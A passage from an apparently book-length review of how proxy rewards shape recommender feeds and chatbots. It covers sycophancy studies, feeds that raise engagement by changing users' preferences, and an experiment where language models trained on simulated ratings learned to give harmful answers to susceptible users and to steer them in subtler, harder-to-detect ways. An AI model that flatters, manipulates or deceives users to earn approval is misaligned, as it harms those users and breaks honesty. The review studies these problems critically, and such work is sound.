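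People still rated the endorsing chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it objective or honest when it had only repeated their own view. A developer who counted thumbs-ups would have chosen the endorsing version, and one who counted return visits might well have done the same. This is a problem for OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back.

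The experiments have no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. The main results also come from asking people, right after a single conversation, what they would do, and their answers may not match what they did a week later.

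Ratings from ordinary use fit the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) flags real conversations that could disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the comparison can't show that they liked the harmful part.

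### Does sycophancy come from ratings?

If users' and raters' preferences caused sycophancy, it should appear when developers start training models on those preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers tested how often each copy dropped a correct answer under pressure, sided with an opinion the user stated, or gave social validation, such as accepting the user's framing or avoiding direct guidance.

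| Test | Model | After learning to imitate text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
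| Gives social validation | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of replies, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present before this training. Supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training in these models, and Yang and colleagues found that its examples were, on average, about as sycophantic as those used in preference training.

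The largest late increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In that stage, the share of cases in which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The study doesn't explain why, but the checks didn't measure whether anyone approved of the answers.

Human approval may still have played a part earlier. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from larger commercial models, which their developers had trained on preferences. If those models had learned to flatter people, the small models could have learned to do the same by copying them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this.

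Other studies find that preference training does matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at the preference stage. Six other methods of training on pairs of replies made the model at least as sycophantic. This is partly consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, since three of the four increases they found were in OLMo 3. The study traces the behaviour to a teacher model, whose tendency to agree passes to the student even through examples that look neutral. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

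Part of the disagreement arises because sycophancy covers more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. In some trials they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Models that had only learned to imitate text already gave weight to such claims, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. The same models mostly kept their answers in other trials, where the researchers objected to a correct answer without giving a reason. The released models, which had been trained further, dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

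This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that point and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found that even untuned models often dropped correct answers, but they used increasingly strong rebuttals, including arguments and citations, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

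Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model prefers its own answer to the user's by 1 unit of log-odds, and the user's claim shifts it 2 units towards the user's answer. The model changes its answer, but it wouldn't have if its initial preference had been 5 units. Training after the imitation stage makes models prefer their own answers more strongly, so they can look less sycophantic even if they give the user's claim just as much weight.

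A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite sycophancy. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

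### Is the score at fault, or the rater?

To test whether scores are to blame, suppose OpenAI had collected feedback from the same users at the same moment, but had used the replies they liked as labels for the model to imitate. Some of those replies would have been flattering, so the model would still have learned to flatter. The primary signal that OpenAI credits with holding sycophancy in check was also a reward. The GPT-4o case is therefore evidence against users' quick ratings as a measure of good advice, more than against scores in general.

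Yang and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Their models' tendency to validate users rose mostly before preference training, which made two of the three models less likely to abandon a correct answer.

Training on scores can exaggerate whatever people reward more than imitation would. In Meta's experiment, the original chatbot said "bye" in 0.72% of its replies. If that was also the rate in the training conversations, about 1.4% of the messages with hearts contained the word, since it doubled the chance of a heart. A model that imitated those messages would have said "bye" at the same rate. The two versions trained to earn hearts said it in 2.0% and 2.8% of their replies.

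The programs that passed the raters' tests are the clearest argument against training on scores. A programmer who writes examples for a model to imitate will also make mistakes, but mostly ordinary ones that another programmer knows to look for. Rewarding a model whenever a rater is satisfied removes the mistakes that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. Better tests would catch more of them, but training would still reward the model for exploiting the remaining gaps.

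Asking for the rating later would help in some cases. The man with the restaurant would know more after a year of accounts. But it might not help the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who came away more convinced that they had been right. If they never apologised or heard the other side, they could give the chatbot the same high rating a month later.

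## Can a system earn more reward by changing the user?

What a feed or chatbot shows someone today can affect what they click on, watch or approve of next month. A system that gets its reward from users' responses can therefore earn more either by serving their current preferences better or by changing them so that they give higher rewards. A program learning to read handwritten digits can't change its labels this way, because the label on a 7 stays the same however often the program misreads it.

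### Ten sessions

A feed has ten sessions with a user and picks one item for each. Item X earns a reward of 1 every time and leaves the user unchanged. Item Y earns 0.8 but changes the user so that every later session earns 1.5.

highest reward in the current session: X every time, 10 × 1 = 10

highest total: Y in the first session, 0.8 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.3

The feed can find the second strategy without a model of what the user is thinking. It only has to learn that sessions after Y tend to bring more reward, which is the delayed-reward problem from section 2.

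The log records the same rewards, 0.8 followed by nine of 1.5, whether or not the change is good for the user. Y could be a first chess lesson, dull at the time, that leads to years of enjoyment, or an alarming video that leaves the user anxious and checking for news every hour.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) test for this behaviour by comparing the policy a system has learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting what they call user tampering. In the example, if Y had no effect on the user, it would earn 0.8 every time and the feed would never choose it. So a feed that chooses Y fails the test, even if Y is the chess lesson. The test finds systems that earn more reward by changing people, but it doesn't separate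 good changes from bad ones.

One proposed remedy is to model the user's existing tastes and reward the feed for the engagement this model predicts, instead of the engagement it actually gets. Y would then earn only its 0.8. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who became interested in politics would still see very little of it, because the feed would be rewarded for matching their old tastes.

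### How far ahead the system looks

A feed that counts only the current session picks X. If it counts one more session, it picks Y, which earns a total of 2.3 compared with 2 for X. An obvious safeguard is to limit how many sessions a feed counts, but this has its own problems.

First, some harmful influence increases reward immediately. Suppose item Z earns 1.3 now but cuts the reward from every later session to 0.7. A feed that maximizes only immediate reward shows it, although the total is then at most 7.6 instead of 10. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but reduces trust later. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning horizons.

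A longer horizon also gives a system time to influence users in slower ways and earn reward from doing so. Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the user can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, a system with a long enough horizon will always do best by changing the user. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

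The second problem is that a short-sighted learner may still act in ways that raise its later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a small game in which the learner either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, which earns −0.5 a round, although always cooperating would earn 0.

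When Krueger and colleagues trained learners on the current round alone, using Williams's policy gradient rule from section 2, nearly all of them defected. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, the learners often cooperated. A learner that was cooperating had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward was higher and the outer loop copied it. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

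A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a feed and keeps the most successful. Suppose it has a hundred versions, each trained only on the current session, and three happen to show Y at the start. By the tenth session those three earn 1.5 and the rest earn 1, so the company keeps one of the three. It has then chosen a feed that changes users, though nobody intended this and no version planned ahead.

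The company would not see this advantage if it moved each version to a new group of users after every session, because the benefit would go to the next version. Krueger and colleagues tried this remedy, called context swapping. It largely worked in the game but did not work well in their simulated news site, where readers became more interested in any topic the site put at the top and came back less often if they disliked what they saw. The outer loop made the system's click predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift further and the readership change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up the whole audience. So a system can also improve its results by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, without changing anyone's mind.

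### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a feed makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

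They trained the feed with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With a left-wing user, the trained feed spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, on whom it had no effect.

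This strategy is unsurprising. If the user reaches the 75% limit, the last 15 posts bring 11.25 clicks on average, nearly as many as the 12 that 30 left-wing posts would bring at the starting rate. But the strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. In this simulation, a company could therefore have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward, but training produced it every time.

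Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such shifts before releasing a new feed, and train the feed to avoid them. Their simulated users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and users with certain tastes are more predictable and therefore more profitable. The researchers scored each feed's choices against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that chose at random, which was a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They trained the penalised systems on all three scores and the others on only the first.

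| System | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking further ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49 and also below the plain short-sighted system's result. The penalised systems do well in the last two columns, as expected, since the researchers trained them on those scores. The penalty would also discourage the chess lesson, because it treats any departure from the two reference points as a possible harm.

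A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated logs of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It also depends on knowing in advance how tastes lead to choices, which is much harder with real people.

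In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which users change and made some changes increase the system's reward. The results show that ordinary training methods will find such an opportunity if one exists, but they can't show how often one exists with real users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with chatbots. The researchers trained small language models of that time on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved of answers that were bad for them. The models learned to give those answers within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the simulated users approved of such answers, a model learned to recognise those users from what it could read about them, and kept giving sensible answers to the other 98%.

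Targeting susceptible users would barely change a chatbot's average rating. If 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful answers 1 and sound answers 0, while everyone else does the reverse, a chatbot that always gives sound answers averages 0.98. One that gives harmful answers only to the susceptible users averages 1. The trained models also tended to score about the same as the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In another, the trained model stopped telling an outright falsehood but steered the user in a subtler way that was harder to detect.

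All the users were simulated, and the researchers assumed that at least a few real people would rate answers the same way. Most of the experiment also concerned weaknesses that users already had. In the setting that came closest to changing the user, ratings depended on what the user decided to do after getting advice, and the model learned to sway that decision. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

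### Which self should the system serve?

If a system can change its users' preferences, even a designer who could measure those preferences perfectly would have to decide which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant serves her current wishes, it also has an incentive to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she is relaxed than when it has to keep nagging her.

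In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one earns −100 but turns him into a believer, who rates every further one at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because doing so breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

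| Whose judgement counts | The trouble with it |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | It gives up on improvements that only the system could bring about |
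| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must prefer the result to no system at all | If the versions disagree, doing nothing may be the only option |

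Feeds trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement are closest to the first answer, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues place the usual training of chatbots on human ratings closest to the second, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

A system that serves the preferences a person has at the start gains nothing by changing them, which makes this option look safest, but the system may also resist changes the person makes on their own. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep feeding them to him and try to draw him back if he loses interest. Serving the original preferences can even lead the system to cause a change in the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition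 is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable. If the story were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob loathed it until he got used to it and then wouldn't give it up, the numbers would still be −100 and +100, but most people would call the change help. The last answer in the table avoids this difficulty by requiring all of Bob's possible selves to agree. They disagree in both stories, so it rules out the exercise too.

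Several of the answers also depend on comparing the system with doing nothing, but it's unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which has to put something at the top. A random feed, a list of recent posts and no app at all would each affect people differently. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer, but they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, mostly in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which wishes should count.

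### An experiment with sleep reminders

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret than a simulation, because researchers can't see anyone's preferences directly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in April and May 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until one had appeared in the user's feed.

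Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The group that was supposed to sleep more spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours, and 2.18% more time on it overall. The effect outlasted the campaign, with total use up by about 1% for six weeks and late-night use still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the campaign made the recommender explore. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, like the "greedy" learner in section 1 that stopped choosing a good action after a few bad results. The reminders produced new data, and the system adjusted. In line with this, the categories that gained most in the feed tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

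I find the increase in use more convincing than the explanation. Only 18.5% of the chosen users were served a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole effect came through the people the campaign reached, a single short clip nearly doubled their late-night use, which is a surprisingly large response. The measured changes in the feed are also small. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06%, and games from 3.92% to 4.07%. The system may have become better at choosing videos within each category, as Luo and colleagues suggest, but we can't confirm that from these shares. They also report that celebrity content increased most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their theory predicts, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

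### Has the user changed, or only the feed?

If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign mainly changed the platform's estimate of its users' preferences, and the users had liked this kind of video all along. This differs from Bob's conversion, although both increase engagement.

In a log, a change in a user's taste is easy to confuse with a change in what the feed offers her. Suppose a woman watched 5 cooking videos a day in January and 20 a day in June. If the feed offered her 10 a day in January and 40 in June, she watched half of them both times, and her taste for cooking may not have changed. If it offered her 25 a day throughout, she went from watching a fifth of them to four-fifths, so either her taste has changed or the feed has found better cooking videos.

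Luo and colleagues separate what the feed offered from how much of it users played. The feed offered a different mix, and users also played a larger share of what it offered in almost every category. The researchers attribute this increase to better matching. They can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform, though figures for live streams stayed flat, which is evidence against it.

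Habit could also have played a part. People paid to use social media less in the experiment from section 6 were still using it less weeks after the payments stopped, so a temporary change in use can have lasting effects on the user. A week of later nights might similarly lead people to keep using the feed more afterwards. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But someone can get used to staying up late while the feed also learns what to show them at that hour.

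A platform could test this by resetting the recommender's profiles of users to what they were before the campaign and not updating them for a while. It would do this for some users who saw a reminder and for users who saw none. If those who saw a reminder still watched more, the difference would be in the users themselves. The platform can't make this comparison during ordinary operation, because the feed and the user change together.

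Even a clear answer wouldn't show whether the users were better off, which Luo and colleagues did not measure. Someone can have genuinely liked celebrity videos for years and still wish they had slept instead of watching them.

Researchers know much less about whether feeds change what people like or believe. The Facebook and Instagram experiment in section 6 is some evidence against large, fast changes in political feeling, but it doesn't cover slower changes or other kinds of taste. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They could measure it in their simulation because they had written the users' preferences themselves. A platform can only infer preferences from its users' choices, which are limited to what the feed has already shown them.

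## Which signals track users' interests better?

A company can ask users whether a video was worth their time instead of inferring it from their behaviour. But few people answer surveys, and a feed has to rank videos before anyone watches them. Platforms therefore collect a small sample of answers and use supervised learning to predict how everyone else would have answered.

In 2021, YouTube said that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts the missing ones, and YouTube checks the predictions against ratings left out of the training data. The stars are the model's labels, and its predictions help to rank the feed. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't tell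 whether this is true, because they don't know how much weight YouTube gives to predicted ratings compared with predicted clicks.

### Facebook's interest survey

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank videos. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day and reduces each one to a yes or a no. A small model learns to predict the answer. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes, so it doesn't have to learn each user's tastes from scratch. Facebook gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost in the ranking and moves those with a low one down.

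Meta compared this model with the rule it had used before to guess people's interests:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the video, match or not | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of its predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would pick out about 370, of which about 180 would be matches, while the new model would pick out about 410, of which about 260 would be matches. The improvement is large, but the old rule was right slightly less often than calling every video a poor match, which would have been right 61% of the time.

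In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Since ratings and engagement rose together, the test doesn't show which Meta would choose if they conflicted. The survey question also leaves out much of what section 6 discussed. The man watching fight clips at one in the morning could truthfully answer that they matched his interests. Surveys may also matter less elsewhere on Facebook, since Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes ranking the Video tab by what people are most likely to engage with.

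### Who answers?

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that people respond less than 2% of the time. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, or about one every three months from someone who watches 100 videos a day. Kuaishou could ask more often, but each question interrupts people.

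With so few answers, ordinary training would give them little influence compared with clicks and watch times. Li and colleagues therefore added a small set of weights that only the questionnaire answers can change. They also added a training objective that pushes the main ranking to put videos people were satisfied with above those they weren't. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Seven-day retention, which measures whether people keep coming back, rose by only 0.04%.

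People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a company shows a survey to 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 5% answer, and 9,000 light users, of whom 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. It gets 140 answers, 61% of them from satisfied users, although only 53% of all 10,000 users are satisfied. It can correct this by counting each heavy user's answer 20 times and each light user's 100 times, which is inverse propensity scoring (section 2).

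This correction works only if the people who answer are typical of their group. If dissatisfied light users are three times as likely to answer as satisfied ones, only a quarter of the light users' answers will be positive, and it will give about 31% instead of 53%. Nothing in the data would reveal the error. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe how Meta weights answers to another survey by age, region, time on the platform and past activity, but such weights can't correct for the mood someone was in.

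The timing of the question affects the sample too. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, to make sure they have an opinion. Its survey therefore leaves out people who skipped at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also surveyed people about videos they had skipped.

### What the question measures

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 people, mostly from platforms and universities. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual posts. One of those five said its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

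A prediction that weak can still help a feed that has thousands of videos to choose from. If predicted and actual ratings both follow a bell curve, the top 1% of videos by predicted rating would get actual ratings about half a standard deviation above average. But the feed would also choose videos that the survey model overrates, as in section 5. The workshop's participants found that the same model could do well on content about cats and badly on content about politics.

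Answers also depend on wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also tend to give fours and fives on five-point scales, so YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option.

A company can exploit this sensitivity to wording by choosing a survey question for the answers it produces. Several platforms have tested different questions to find ones whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

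### Why short tests mislead

Many platforms also score posts for quality, using paid raters, models trained on raters' judgements, or simple rules. These scores don't depend on who sees the post. They often conflict with predicted engagement, so using them usually reduces engagement somewhat at first.

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these quality scores. After a month the group was more active than everyone else by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but after two years it was less active. YouTube's results also reversed over time when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group.

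Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Such a test would have shown Facebook that quality scores reduce activity, and would probably have led YouTube to drop its change. A company can find the longer-term effect only by keeping some users on the old version for months, which delays any benefit to them. Many of these figures come from leaked documents or companies' own statements, and Cunningham and colleagues favour wider use of quality scores and surveys, so the cases may not be typical.

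Another measure of quality is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. Suppose one post gets 100 likes, all from one political side, and another gets 30 from each side. The first post ranks higher by total likes, but the second ranks higher, by 30 to 0, if each post is scored by its likes from the side that liked it less. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be of much higher quality. This approach can rank a minority's justified complaint too low, because the complaint may never appeal to the majority.

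### Unwanted clicks

Someone may open a video out of curiosity, watch for a while and realise they don't want it. Most systems count this as a success because the person clicked. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the viewer's state tolerance in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, and test whether a feed improves when it stops treating such clicks as signs of interest.

The researchers worked with a Chinese video service. They counted a click as tolerance if the person then watched a smaller share of the video than they usually watch. In one pair of tests, they gave these clicks the same label as no click at all. In another pair, they kept the clicks as positive examples but gave them less weight, depending on how far the person's viewing fell below their own average.

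Zou and colleagues report average gains in next-day retention of 0.67% and 0.36% in two tests, which ran for seven days with 80,000 users in each group. If about half the users came back each day, chance would often produce a difference of 0.25 percentage points on a single day. Averaging over a week reduces this, but not by much if the same people tend to come back every day. Chance could therefore explain part of the gains, especially the smaller one.

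People spent less time watching. Zou and colleagues think this is because the new labels removed hesitation that had lengthened sessions without adding value. But the labels depend on the share of each video watched, which favours short videos (section 4), and a shift towards short videos could explain at least part of the decrease.

Measuring people against their own average also means some of their clicks will always count as tolerance, even if they enjoyed everything. To avoid this, a company could combine several signals and compare them with survey answers. YouTube says it gives little weight to a person's shares if they share everything, including videos they rate at one or two stars. Suppose two people are satisfied with half of what they watch. Ann shares 10% of the videos that satisfy her and 1% of the others, so there is a 91% chance that a video she shares satisfied her. Ben shares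 10% of both kinds, so a video he shares is no more likely to have satisfied him than any other. The company needs some ratings from each of them, or from similar people, to tell them apart.

### Why retention is still the measure

The companies in these studies judge new signals largely by whether people come back. Companies can measure return visits for every user without a survey, and these visits reflect the lasting use that companies want better than clicks do. Surveys of general satisfaction would be closer to what users want, but they are too noisy to guide most decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 survey answers from each of two groups.

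Engagement-based ranking does well by this standard. Platforms that kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years found that those users came back less often and spent less time. When Facebook and Instagram tried this in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

Retention can miss large differences in how much a feed is worth to its users, though. In section 6's model of a user with two selves, the user opens the app whether a session is worth 5 to them or nothing, and stops only when its value falls below zero. A company that measures only whether they return couldn't distinguish the best version of its feed from one that is barely worth opening. People may also come back out of habit, or because all their friends are there.

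Surveys judged by how well they predict retention share this blind spot. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, and that others weren't. A company that keeps the first kind and drops the second will end up with surveys that track its own interests. Bakhshi and colleagues set out to write a survey question that predicts retention. It asks how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen, and they report that it predicts next-day retention better than clicks, likes or other surveys do. Someone who can't break the habit of checking the app could honestly answer "very likely".

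Some systems are trained even more directly to increase future use. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines the reward as a weighted sum of play time, likes, shares and other actions. The weights are based on how each action relates to the time people later spend in the app, so "satisfaction" here means future use.

### A broadcaster's aims

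Public broadcasters have a duty to serve all of society, so they have reasons to measure other things. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of choosing programmes for the streaming service of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. The test covered 109,318 users over two weeks in 2025.

| Method | Clicks per recommendation | Average share of programme watched | Share of catalogue recommended | Recommendations from the most popular 2% |
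|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% |

The nearest-neighbours method recommends programmes whose viewing records resemble those of programmes the user has watched. It is the simplest of the three personalised methods, but people watched more of what it recommended than of what the other two did. It also drew on more of the catalogue and relied less on hits. On these two measures of public value, Hauck and colleagues found no trade-off with engagement, although they had expected one. The method did slightly worse than the others on variety within each list.

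ARD's measures are proxies too. The random list scores best on both catalogue measures and on variety, but people ignore 99% of its recommendations. A system that maximised those measures alone would serve the public badly. ARD used the measures to compare finished systems and did not train any system to raise them.

### Feedback in words

Written criticism gives more information than a score but less than a correct answer. If a short story gets 62 out of 100, the writer can't tell from the score what is wrong with it. A comment that the ending depends on a letter nobody has mentioned before identifies a problem to fix but doesn't supply a better ending. YouTube collects a little of this feedback when it asks viewers why they gave a video a low or high rating.

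Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written comments make a better reward model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story before scoring it. Having a real expert judge every story this way would be too expensive, so they trained a copy of the small model as a proxy judge.

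One version of the proxy learned to predict only the expert's scores, and another learned to write out the whole assessment before giving a score. Both started with about 20,000 of the expert's judgements and received new ones as the writer improved. The writer over-optimised against the scores-only proxy within 200 training steps of every update, meaning that the expert's scores for its stories fell while the proxy's scores kept rising. With the proxy trained on full assessments, updates every 800 steps were enough for the writer to improve as much as it did when it trained directly on the expert's scores.

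In this experiment the writer never saw the expert's comments. It still learned from the proxy's scores, and the comments made the proxy a better judge. One likely reason is that a score gives the proxy one label per story, while a written assessment gives it hundreds, one for each token (see section 3). In another version, the proxy trained on the expert's comments without the scores and did just as well as with both.

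Some of the advantage may come from reasoning, because one proxy reasoned in words before scoring and the other produced a number immediately. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model. A human expert would also need longer to write an assessment than to give a score, though they would have to read the story either way.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

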